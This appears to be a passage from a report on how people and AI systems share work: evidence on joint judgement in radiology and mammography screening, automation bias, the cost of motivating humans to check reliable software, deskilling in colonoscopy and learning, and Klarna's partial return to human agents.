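The person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed in 2024. They suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when the AI is wrong. Someone who is barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews can't tell, and will overrule the AI when it is right. The combined scores weren't just the average of the person's score and the AI's, which would have been 64% for reviews and 77% for birds.

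This supports the view that each task should go to whichever does it better, but that a person who is better should still have the machine's help. As models improve, tasks tend to move from the bird row, where people are better, to the hotel row, where the machine is. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed an earlier experiment with good joint results and concluded that the gains probably came partly from knowledge that people had and the model lacked, an advantage that shrinks as models get better.

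Creative work may be an exception. In Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis, people working with AI beat the better of the two alone by 0.19 standard deviations when they had to produce something, such as a text or an image, but did worse by 0.27 when they had to choose among fixed options. The gain is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. The researchers think creative tasks often combine a part that needs insight with a routine part that AI can fill in, so the work divides naturally.

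In the 2026 analysis, pairs also did better, both against people alone and against the better of the two, when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. This favours assigning work case by case, or at least part by part, over having both judge everything. But the analysis included many such comparisons without correcting for their number, and experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways. In the 2024 analysis, only three experiments had fixed the division in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 was not statistically significant.

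### Why a better reader did not help radiologists

The best evidence on why joint judgement fails comes from a study of chest X-rays. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 professional radiologists assessed scans from a set of 324 past patients. They sometimes saw only the scan, and sometimes also saw the patient's clinical history, an AI's probability for each condition, or both. The researchers measured accuracy against the pooled opinion of five experienced chest specialists, who had the clinical history. The AI did not have it, but was still more accurate than 78% of the radiologists.

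Seeing the AI's probabilities did not make the radiologists more accurate on average, although their estimates moved closer to the AI's and they took about 4% longer. The probabilities improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and reduced it when the AI was unsure. Clinical history did improve accuracy, so the radiologists could contribute something the AI lacked.

Agarwal and colleagues traced the failure to two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight, about 0.26, compared with 0.88 for their own. An ideal reasoner would give both a weight of 1. The radiologists also treated the AI's evidence as independent of theirs, even though they and the AI had looked at the same scan.

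A person who ignores the overlap between the AI's evidence and her own can revise her estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose a condition affects 10% of patients, and a radiologist who has noticed a shadow on the scan puts the probability of disease at 60%. The AI's estimate, based on the same shadow, is 30%. She should probably lower her estimate, because the same evidence led the AI to a lower figure. But 30% is three times the usual rate, so if she treats it as independent evidence, she will raise her estimate instead, to 67% with the weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated. They found that ignoring the overlap would move a radiologist's estimate the wrong way in 22.5% of assessments, and in those the AI's advice did make the radiologists less accurate.

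They then calculated who should assess which scans for airspace opacity, a cloudy area in the lung, based on how the radiologists had behaved. If missing a case is very costly, radiologists should take part in 51% of the scans, mostly without seeing the AI's figure, and the AI alone should decide the rest. That would reduce errors compared with having a radiologist read everything, and would save $4.90 of the roughly $10 that each reading costs. If a miss costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every scan. This is the clearest result in favour of deciding case by case. It also supports the cost rule, because an assisted radiologist takes at least as long as an unassisted one.

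The AI in this experiment dated from 2019 and used only images. The radiologists looked at 50 examples of its output first, and longer experience might have taught them when to trust it. Even with so little practice, 48% of them improved with its help. Autor and Manyika (2025), in *A Better Way to Think About AI*, blame the tool's design. They argue that its makers built it to read scans like a radiologist, so a doctor who disagreed with it could only accept or reject its figure, not discuss it as with a colleague. They cite a study of 2,133 difficult medical cases in which combining physicians with AI models gave 15 to 20% more correct diagnoses than an AI alone, because each caught clues that the other missed.

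Better design may well help, but the evidence that explanations are enough is weak. In the 2024 analysis, it made no significant difference whether the AI explained its answers or stated its confidence. In the 2026 analysis, explanations were associated with larger gains over people alone, but Vaccaro and colleagues report no such link for beating the better of the person or the AI alone.

### How much the two already have in common

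The model by Amin and colleagues, in which people treat the machine's advice as independent evidence, shows how strong a machine has to be before it should work alone. The person and the machine each draw on some of a large pool of clues, and the overlap, λ, is the share of the machine's clues that the person already has. Let P be the strength of the person's evidence, M the strength of the machine's, and B the strength of what both know about typical cases. Strength here means precision, so doubling it halves the average squared error of the evidence. The expected errors are

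person alone: 1/(B + P)

machine alone: 1/(B + M)

together: 1/T + 2λM/T², where T = B + P + M

The last term is the penalty for overlap, which is zero if the person and the machine share no clues. The table gives the thresholds when B and P are both 1, so a machine of strength 1 is exactly as good as the person.

| Share of the machine's clues that the person already has | Advice helps the person if the machine's strength is above | The machine should work alone if its strength is above |
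|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0 | 2.56 |
| 50% | 0 | 1.41 |
| 60% | 0.40 | 1.21 |
| 75% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At 25% overlap, the pair is the best choice until the machine is more than two and a half times as strong as the person. At 75% overlap, the pair is never the best choice, so the machine should take over as soon as it is stronger than the person. More generally, a pair can beat both its members only if λ is below ½ + P/(2(B + P)).

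In this model, a person who has at least one clue the machine lacks, and who reasons ideally and knows exactly how far their evidence overlaps with the machine's, always adds something, however strong the machine. The model's case for full automation therefore comes entirely from people's mistakes in combining evidence, which training or a better display might reduce. The model ignores wages, however, so the improvement may be too small to be worth paying for. On the chest X-rays, the best possible combination of radiologist and AI scored 0.88, against 0.85 for the AI alone, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

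Separate evidence can be worth much more than that. In an example from Amin and colleagues, one person in 1,000 has a disease, and a doctor and an AI each catch 70% of cases while raising a false alarm for 1% of healthy people. One alarm on its own means a 6.5% chance of disease. If both raise the alarm and their evidence is independent, the chance is 83%. This gives an insurer a reason to have handlers gather new evidence by interviewing claimants and inspecting damage, instead of rereading a file that the software has already read. It also gives some support to those who want to keep people involved, but only where those people have something of their own to add.

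### Sorting scans in Sweden

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every breast screening mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this double reading or screening with AI. The software gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist read those with low or intermediate scores, and two read those with high scores, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. Lund University reports that the software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to look at.

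| | Two radiologists | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |
| Share of all these cancers that screening caught (sensitivity) | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are those that screening missed and that were found before the next round or within two years. There were 12% fewer with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the result is compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to show that AI was no more than 20% worse, and it did.

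*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports 1.4 extra cancers per 1,000 women found at screening, which account for most of the significant rise in sensitivity. The drop of 0.2 in interval cancers contributed only slightly. Some cancers found at screening would never have harmed anyone, and finding more of those would raise sensitivity without helping women. But sensitivity rose for invasive cancers and not for those that had not yet spread into nearby tissue, so harmless cancers are less likely to explain the whole rise.

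Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of the mammograms went to a single reader, so 1,000 mammograms needed about 1,100 readings instead of 2,000, a drop of about 45%.

Sorting avoids the errors behind the poor results in the chest X-ray experiment, because nobody has to combine the software's probability with their own to decide how many people will read a scan. The software only has to rank scans well enough to pick out the few that most need a second reader, so the saving doesn't depend on how well radiologists use advice.

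Sorting is a less likely explanation for the extra cancers detected, because no mammogram had more readers than before and most had fewer. Radiologists probably found them because of the marks, or because they looked harder at scans they knew were high-risk. A mark may be easier to use well than a probability, because a radiologist can look at the spot and judge it herself. The trial didn't test sorting and marks separately, so this is a guess.

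The trial does not show synergy either. It compared radiologists using AI with radiologists alone and had no group in which the AI worked by itself, so it is unknown whether the radiologists improved on what their software could have done alone. In a separate trial, ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists and an AI assessed the same women's mammograms, and the AI alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as the two radiologists, with a margin of error from 0.93 to 1.04. Radiologists still conferred over the scans the AI flagged, so it did not work entirely without them.

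Even so, the trial is strong evidence for deciding case by case and for giving work to whichever does it more cheaply. It also fits the staged view, because the researchers checked after the first 80,033 women that cancer detection had not dropped. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the rates as 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. Joint judgement is a problem for the staged view, though, because if the machine is already better than the reviewer, the checks in HAIF's second tier may lower accuracy for as long as the tier lasts.

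### An experiment that would settle more

Researchers still don't know whether people can learn to use a strong machine's advice, or whether dividing the work causes better results or merely goes with them. An insurer could test both by putting the same closed claims through five arrangements:

- a handler alone
- the software alone
- a handler who sees the software's recommendation
- a handler who sees only the clauses that the software has marked
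- the software deciding most claims and passing the rest to a handler who doesn't see its answer

The insurer would randomly assign claims and arrangements to handlers, and no handler would see the same claim twice. To have an 80% chance of telling 90% accuracy from 92%, it needs about 3,200 claims under each arrangement. The same 3,200 claims can be used for all five arrangements, so having senior colleagues establish the right answers costs about $96,000 at $30 a claim.

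For a year, half of the handlers who see recommendations should also get weekly feedback on when the software was right and when they were. If their results become better than the software's, the problem with joint judgement was largely lack of practice, and quality is a good reason to keep a person in the decision. If sorting claims between handlers and software still does better after a year, the insurer should divide them that way. If the software alone does as well as every other arrangement, the insurer needs a reason other than quality to keep a person in the decision.

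Part of the sample has to be live claims, because a closed file contains only what someone wrote down. On a live claim, the handler can telephone the claimant and find out something the software doesn't know.

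## Whether people can still take over when the machine fails

Keeping people as a fallback helps only if they notice when the machine fails and can still do its work. The share of failures they correct is the share they notice multiplied by the share of those they handle correctly. If claims software wrongly refuses 100 claims, and the handler reviewing its refusals notices 40 of the errors and decides 70% of those correctly, 28 claimants get the right answer. If practice raised her accuracy to 80%, four more would, but if she noticed 80 of the errors instead of 40, 28 more would.

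After an outage only her accuracy matters, because everyone can see that the system is down.

### Noticing

People who watch a machine work are slower to spot a problem and take over than people who do the work themselves. Engineers call this the out-of-the-loop problem. In 1995 Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested it with a simulated driving task in which an expert system helped people choose a route. After the system broke down, people who had let it make all the decisions took longer to decide than those who had been deciding for themselves, and they understood the situation less well.

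In a classic 1993 experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh, participants tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while automation monitored a set of engine gauges. They had to step in whenever the automation missed a fault. For some participants the automation caught a constant share of the faults, and for others the share rose and fell every ten minutes. Participants with the constant automation caught about 33% of the faults it missed, compared with 82% for those with the variable kind. People whose only job was to monitor the gauges did it well, so the trouble came from having other work to do, as people in most jobs have. Buyers usually want machines with constant reliability, but participants monitored that kind less carefully.

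Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, leads to two kinds of error. People make omission errors when they fail to act because the machine didn't prompt them, and commission errors when they follow a wrong prompt. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both in a simulated flight task in 1999. When the automated aid didn't flag an event, people using it missed the event 41% of the time, while people with only the gauges missed it 3% of the time. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, people followed it about 65% of the time.

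The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment made the opposite mistake and gave the AI's evidence too little weight. But they had no other task and had to state a probability of their own. A handler with a long queue and an "approve" button is more like Skitka's participants.

Practising the work unaided may not cure automation bias, because even a fully skilled doctor can defer to a wrong suggestion. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter to a medical journal by van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), describes the bias as a failure of judgement at the bedside, separate from the slow change in what a doctor practises.

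### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to the 2012 final report by the BEA, the French accident investigator, the aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet on autopilot when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The captain had just left the cockpit to rest. The airspeed readings no longer agreed, so the autopilot switched off and left the two co-pilots to fly by hand.

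The false readings lasted about a minute at most. The procedure for unreliable airspeed is to hold a known pitch and engine power until the readings return, but the co-pilots did not follow it. One of them pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and lost speed until the wings could no longer hold it up. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but the crew never identified the stall, and the aircraft hit the water less than four and a half minutes after the disconnection.

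The crew noticed at once that the autopilot had stopped because an alarm sounded, but they did not understand what state the aircraft was in. The stall warning made this harder. At very low speeds, the system treated its own measurements as invalid and the warning stopped, so lowering the nose, which was the right response, could set it off again. The BEA also found that neither co-pilot had received high-altitude training in manual flying or the unreliable-airspeed procedure.

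A fallback worker may know that something is wrong and still be unable to take over. A handler has much more time than a pilot and can read a file from the beginning. But if 700 files arrive on the morning the software fails, she has to decide quickly which of last week's decisions to distrust.

### Better machines make checking more expensive

Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises a result by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School. The more reliable the machine, the more an employer has to pay to get a person to check it carefully. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

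The reason is simple if the employer can't see how hard someone is checking and pays for correct results instead. Let p be the machine's error rate, c what a careful check costs the worker in effort, and R the bonus for each correct result. A worker who approves everything is right whenever the machine is right. Checking helps her only when the machine is wrong, so it raises her expected bonus by p × R. She will check only if

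p × R ≥ c, or R ≥ c/p

Suppose that a check costs a handler $20 worth of effort and catches every error, and that each error would cost the insurer $1,000.

| Software's error rate | What a check saves the insurer on average | Bonus needed for each correct claim |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | $200 | $100 |
| 10% | $100 | $200 |
| 5% | $50 | $400 |
| 1% | $10 | $2,000 |

Checking a claim is worth the $20 of effort as long as the software's error rate is above 2%. But the insurer has to pay the bonus on every correct claim, including the many the software got right by itself, so paying for results stops being worthwhile once the error rate falls to about 14%. Between those rates, the insurer would gain from careful checking but does better not to pay for it. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a rational manager may respond by delaying a better system, relying on the machine alone and accepting some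 failures, or choosing a less reliable machine to keep people engaged.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that under any payment rule based only on accuracy, the cost of sustaining workers' effort grows without limit as the machine's error rate approaches zero. Their proof covers random spot checks, bonuses for reaching a target and comparisons between workers. Under the best rules, the cost may grow much more slowly than in the table, but still without limit.

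The model assumes that workers care only about money and effort, and that an employer can't pay them a negative amount. Real handlers also take pride in their work and can lose their jobs. A fine of $2,000 for each missed error would restore the incentive in the last row at little cost to the insurer, but few people would accept a job on those terms.

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors and paying a bonus for catching them. The employer makes the machine give a wrong answer on a small random share of tasks where the right answer is already known. If an insurer plants errors in 5% of claims and pays the handler $400 for each one she corrects, checking a claim earns her $20 on average (5% of $400). The insurer also pays an average of $20 per claim, whether the software is wrong 10% of the time or 0.1%. Bara's framework for staged handovers uses planted errors to measure reviewers, while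 Yin and colleagues' proposal also uses them to give reviewers a reason to check.

Planting errors works only if handlers can't tell them from real ones. Yin and colleagues suggest altering the machine's answer slightly or reusing its past mistakes. Past mistakes look natural but run out, and a new model may make different ones. An insurer that plants errors in live files also needs a reliable way to remove the ones handlers miss.

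In other models too, a better machine may not produce better joint work. In *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a more capable AI improves the quality of some workers' output and lowers that of others, depending on their abilities. One remedy it considers is paying workers directly for checking, which requires some way to observe it. Software can log that a handler opened the policy but not whether she thought about it. In *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), workers choose their effort according to how good they believe the machine is, so the gain from an upgrade depends partly on how accurate that belief is.

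Knowledge at Wharton's summary also recommends machines that are predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, so that people can concentrate on the tasks the machines do badly. This supports sorting cases and telling the handler which kinds of claim the software gets wrong.

### What a supervisor never finds out

De Véricourt and Gürkan show in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* that a supervisor can also fail to learn from experience how far to trust the machine. In their model, a machine gives recommendations on a series of high-stakes decisions, such as whether to perform a biopsy, and a person decides each time whether to follow them. The person finds out whether the machine was right only if she acts. A biopsy shows whether there was a cancer, but if she doesn't order one, she usually learns nothing.

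Suppose a doctor and a machine disagree about 100 patients. In 50 cases only the doctor wants a biopsy, and in the other 50 only the machine recommends one. If she always follows her own judgement, she gets biopsy results for the first 50 only. She learns how often the machine would have missed a cancer she suspected, but not how often she missed one the machine suspected, so she can't work out whether she or the machine is better.

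De Véricourt and Gürkan find that such a supervisor may keep overruling the machine regularly without ever settling whether she should. She may also come to believe that the machine is better when it isn't. More cases don't help, because they are missing the same information.

An insurer has the same gap in its data on refused claims, and can fill it with the random sample of claims that both a handler and the software decide. A hospital can't order biopsies at random as easily, but it can follow up the patients who didn't have one.

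### Do experienced people lose the skill?

Bainbridge's argument and the skill models use a theory of forgetting to predict whether someone who notices the failure can still do the work. There are now some measurements to compare with those predictions.

In the best-known study of pilots, Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) graded sixteen airline pilots as they flew routine and unusual situations in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' skills in scanning the instruments and controlling the aircraft by hand were mostly intact, even though many said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that goes with flying by hand, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding which navigation step came next and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots who let their minds wander while the automation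 was flying tended to do worse at these tasks.

Nobody had tested these pilots before they started using automation, so the study shows what they found difficult but not which skills they had lost. A later experiment also produced a different result for hand skills. Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann (2016) had 126 airline pilots fly an approach by hand in a simulator, and long-haul pilots, who make far fewer landings, flew less precisely than short-haul ones. Together, the studies suggest that hand skills last longer than the knowledge of what to do next. Office work depends almost entirely on that knowledge, so the finding is a concern for claims handlers.

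The most discussed measurement comes from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and software can now mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that began using such software in late 2021, where the date determined whether an examination used it. They compared 795 examinations from the three months before the software arrived with 648 done without it in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The share of examinations in which they found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5 points (design and results described in Zhou, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*).

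A loss of that size in three months would be alarming, and the critics have found several other possible explanations.

- **Workload.** The number of colonoscopies in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, and Science Media Centre Spain quotes Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, who suggests that the doctors may have been rushed or tired.
- **Time spent looking.** Zhou notes that the study did not report how long doctors took to withdraw the camera, which is when they search for growths.
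- **Different patients.** The examinations before and after were of different people, and it isn't clear that chance alone decided who had one without AI.
- **Secondary results.** The number of adenomas found per examination and the number of advanced ones did not fall significantly, which some critics find hard to square with a real loss of skill, as Margondai and colleagues report.

The last two objections are weaker than they look. The clearest difference between the groups was that the later one had more men (45% compared with 38%), which should have raised its detection rate because men are more likely to have adenomas. Adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, a drop of about a fifth, which is similar in proportion to the main result. This drop was not statistically significant, but it doesn't contradict the main finding. The number of advanced adenomas did not change, though,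 perhaps because they are easier to see.

The workload objection is harder to dismiss. According to Scimex, which carries the study's press release, the detection rate with AI was 25.3%. That is 2.9 percentage points higher than in unaided examinations in the same months and 3.1 points lower than in unaided examinations before the software arrived. If a busier schedule lowered detection both with and without AI, both rates would fall below the earlier one. The same would happen if the doctors had become worse at searching and the software made up only part of the loss. The study can't separate these two explanations.

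If the loss is real, clinical trials of AI may overstate its benefit. Trials often compare examinations with and without the software by doctors who use it regularly. If regular use makes these doctors worse without it, part of the measured gain comes from their own decline. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori make this point in their reply to van de Sande and colleagues and other critics, but they call their study hypothesis-generating and ask for proper trials.

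A Norwegian trial has since looked for the same effect. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, carried out before they had the software, while they used it and after it was taken away. They counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp (a growth of any kind) at least 5 millimetres across, so the rates aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

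| Doctors | Unaided rate before AI | Unaided rate later | When the later unaided work took place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 22.4% | In the same months as work with AI |
| Norway, 6 experienced | 28.3% | 27.2% | After the AI had gone |
| Norway, 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 36.3% | After the AI had gone |

Neither Norwegian change was statistically significant. Among the six experienced doctors, three got better and three got worse. The result is reassuring, but for that group it is also compatible with a fall of about five points. Those doctors found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have relied on it, in which case removing it would have had little effect on them. The less experienced doctors were gaining experience throughout, which could hide some loss of skill.

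The longest study followed doctors for three years and included more than 4,700 matched examinations. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on this work by Okumura and colleagues, reports no decline in the doctors' performance when they examined patients without AI. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster, and the others neither improved nor got worse. The study took place at one centre, and some of the researchers had developed the software.

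Elsewhere the evidence is thinner. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of clinical deskilling only in the Polish study. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues of accountants who had used an automated system, without AI, for more than a decade. When the firm lost the system, the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The study covers one group of accountants, but their conditions are closer to an insurer's than those in a three-month hospital study.

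Ehsan and colleagues give the fullest account of how such a loss might feel to the people it affects. Over a year, they held 24 interviews, five workshops and 52 sessions in which staff thought aloud while using software that drafts radiation treatment plans. The 42 participants were mostly doctors, physicists and planners in cancer care. Planning became 15% faster and the plans improved on the usual measures. After a few months, though, people began to say that their intuition was rusting, that they approved plans too quickly, or that they accepted one without knowing why the software had suggested it.

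None of this measures skill, because nobody tested the participants without the software. Two of the three complaints are about checking too little, which would matter even if the specialists' planning skills were intact. The researchers responded by adding a display of who had changed a plan, when and why, so that users could compare their colleagues' reasoning with the software's suggestion.

Whether experienced people lose skills by using AI, and how quickly, is still contested. The studies that found no loss are small or cover people who gained little from the software, and the result of the study that found a large loss has an obvious alternative explanation.

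### People who never learn it

The evidence is much stronger for people who are still learning. In *AI as Teammate*, Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026) use three terms common in medical education. Deskilling is losing an ability through disuse, never-skilling is failing to develop it, and mis-skilling is learning a flawed version that seems correct.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 52 software developers had to learn an unfamiliar programming library. All of them could search the web and read the instructions, and a randomly chosen half also had an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the developers with AI scored 50% on average and the others 67%. The gap was especially wide on questions about finding errors in code, which is the skill a person needs to check an AI's work. The assistant didn't save a significant amount of time on average. The developers who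 handed all the coding to it finished somewhat faster but learned little about the library.

How much people learned varied with how they used the assistant. Shen and Tamkin identified six patterns of use, and in three of them people kept thinking about the problem and learned about as much as they would have without the assistant. But people chose their own patterns, so those who kept thinking may have been more eager to learn in the first place.

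Hamsa Bastani and colleagues found the same thing among schoolchildren, in a much larger trial. Nearly 1,000 high-school students in Turkey practised mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, with a tutoring version or with only their books and notes. The ordinary chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and the tutoring version by 127%. The students then took an exam without help. Those who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had used only books and notes. The tutoring version, which gave hints instead of answers and was designed with teachers' input, neither significantly lowered exam scores nor raised them, despite the much better practice scores.

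A smaller experiment changed what people had to give up for help. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) had 124 adults solve logic puzzles in which they put six objects in order. In the middle phase, some could give up a small number of points to have the computer reveal where one object belonged. Nobody had help in the first and last phases.

| Help in the middle phase | Average requests per person | Gain from first to last phase, in correct placements a minute |
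|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.95 |
| Expensive | 3.33 | 1.66 |
| Cheap | 6.67 | 1.32 |

Everyone improved, but people with cheap help improved by about a third less than people with none. By the last phase they were as accurate as the others but about 20% slower. The differences in the table are weak evidence, since they pass only a lenient statistical test. Wu and colleagues also found that the share of time people spent working alone before asking for help predicted how much they improved. After accounting for that share, the number of requests did not predict improvement. A trainee who tries first and then asks may therefore lose very little, though people who persist longer may be better learners to begin with.

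Wu and colleagues also used people's results in the middle phase to predict how well they would do alone. The prediction was too high for those who had used the computer's help and too low for those who hadn't. An insurer that judges trainees by the files they complete with the software will overrate those who depend on it.

Mis-skilling has less evidence behind it. Tsim and colleagues cite an experiment in which medical students who saw misleading AI explanations diagnosed less accurately than students who saw none. The misled students' confidence also no longer matched how often they were right. In someone who has to take over from the machine, that is worse than never having learned, because a person who knows they can't do the work will call for help.

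Some software helps people learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with detection software did better in their later colonoscopies than doctors who had trained without it. The study was retrospective and covered only six doctors. Still, the result is plausible because the software marks a spot and leaves the doctor to judge it, whereas a chatbot can supply the whole answer. Wu and colleagues cite a chess study with a similar finding, that the effect depended on whether the AI told players what to do or only directed their attention.

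It is fairly well established that people learn less when a machine does the thinking they would have learned from. The experiments used random assignment, covered different subjects and agreed with one another. But they were short: participants took the quizzes and exams soon after practicing, and nobody followed them into a career to see whether those who started with AI caught up.

### How fast skill comes back

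The skill models differ most in how fast they predict people will regain a lost skill, and there is very little direct evidence on this. Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Lenharo that there is no established solution to deskilling yet.

Attention recovers quickly. In the 1996 flight simulation, people monitored the engine task better after doing it by hand for just ten minutes.

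The best clue about the skill itself is the contrast between the two colonoscopy studies. The Polish doctors did their unaided examinations in the same months as they used AI on other patients, while the Norwegian doctors did theirs after the AI had been removed. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once people stop using the software. If that is right, it fades within months, because the experienced doctors' last phase came on average about four months after the middle one. But the trial never showed a loss, so it can't show a recovery.

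In 1998 Winfred Arthur and colleagues combined 53 studies to estimate how much skill people lose when they stop practicing. After more than a year without practice, the typical person did worse than about 92% of people did just after training. Mental skills faded more than physical ones, as they did among Casner's pilots. Most participants had only recently learned the skill, though, and someone with 20 years' experience probably forgets more slowly. Relearning is also usually faster than learning the first time, which offers some hope to firms with experienced staff but doesn't help staff who never learned the skill.

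Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals schedule periods with the AI switched off and track performance with and without it separately. Separate tracking is difficult because it requires many examinations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall like the Polish one, from 28.4% to 22.4%, a hospital needs about 820 unaided examinations before and 820 after. The Norwegian doctors averaged about 130 in each phase. A hospital can therefore monitor a whole department but not an individual doctor. An insurer whose handlers each decide 20 ordinary claims a week by hand has the same problem, since it would take about a year to detect that one of them had fallen from 80% correct to 75%.

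### Skills that nobody missed

Sceptics point out that people have made this complaint about many earlier tools. Besides the calculator studies, Margondai and colleagues cite an analysis of 57 studies covering more than 400,000 older adults, in which those who used more technology were less likely to suffer cognitive impairment. However, people with healthy minds may simply use more technology, and general cognitive health is not the same as being able to read an insurance policy. Habitual users of satellite navigation, by contrast, have worse spatial memory, though most still get where they are going.

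Surgery is a better example because lives depend on it. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and hospital executive in Ohio, recalls worrying, when younger doctors began to train in keyhole and robotic surgery, that they wouldn't know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or 20 years later, he says, they can deal with many of those complications without opening the abdomen.

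This is one surgeon's memory, and surgeons still sometimes have to switch to an open operation, but it illustrates how a skill can become safe to lose. The new technique first replaced the ordinary operation, while the old skill was still needed for emergencies. It later became good enough to handle many of the emergencies too. In the years between, hospitals had older surgeons who had learned open surgery and could step in.

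By this standard, colonoscopy software is at the first stage. It marks growths that a doctor might overlook, but the doctor still has to steer the camera and expose the whole surface of the bowel. In a letter responding to the Polish study, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov wrote that existing systems give no warning when part of the bowel goes unseen. Claims software is at the second stage for data entry, where another program can catch a wrong figure. It is still at the first stage for refusals, because a person usually has to find and correct the mistake when the software misreads a policy.

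## What happened when organisations moved work to machines

Organisations' histories cover longer periods than the experiments and involve real customers and money. They are weaker evidence because they seldom include a comparison group and most of the figures come from the organisation that made the decision. But they show what managers do when a handover to machines goes worse than they expected.

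### Two famous reversals

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, is probably the most cited example of a firm that replaced people with AI and regretted it. In February 2024 it announced that an assistant built on OpenAI's technology had handled 2.3 million conversations in a month, two-thirds of its customer service chats. According to the announcement (FF News, *Klarna AI assistant handles two-thirds of customer service chats*), the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents and satisfied customers as well as people did. Customers resolved their enquiries in under two minutes instead of 11, and repeat enquiries fell by 25%.

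In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given cost too much weight and that quality had suffered. Customers would now always be able to reach a person. The Star's *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025), which carries the interview, describes a less dramatic change than its headline suggests. Klarna had started by recruiting two agents. Siemiatkowski hoped that remote workers like them would eventually replace the few thousand agents Klarna already used through outside contractors, and he expected Klarna's own workforce to shrink from about 3,000 to 2,500 within a year. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company still wasn't replacing employees who left, apart from hiring these freelance agents.

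The workload of Klarna's assistant kept growing. Klarna equated it to the work of 700 agents in early 2024. The company's figure rose to 800 in May 2025, according to *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service* (March, 2025), and to 853 that November, according to CX Dive (2025). Customers regained only the option of dealing with a person in cases the assistant handled badly.

The 2024 claim of equal satisfaction and the 2025 admission of lower quality can both be true. Siemiatkowski later said that customers are often better served by AI on basic tasks, such as checking a payment, and more satisfied with a skilled person on complex ones. Suppose customers rate human agents 4.3 out of 5 on every kind of question, and rate the assistant 4.5 on simple questions and 3.5 on hard ones. If four questions in five are simple, the assistant also averages 4.3, and a manager who sees only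 the average won't know that one customer in five is getting much worse service.

Klarna's stock-market filing put the assistant's savings for 2024 at $39 million, which The Information called "pitifully small". Spread over 800 agents, that is about $49,000 each, a plausible yearly cost for an agent. Other firms may save less. Siemiatkowski acknowledged that Klarna's phone menus and help pages had not been especially good before it introduced the assistant, so some of the gain may have come from fixing those.

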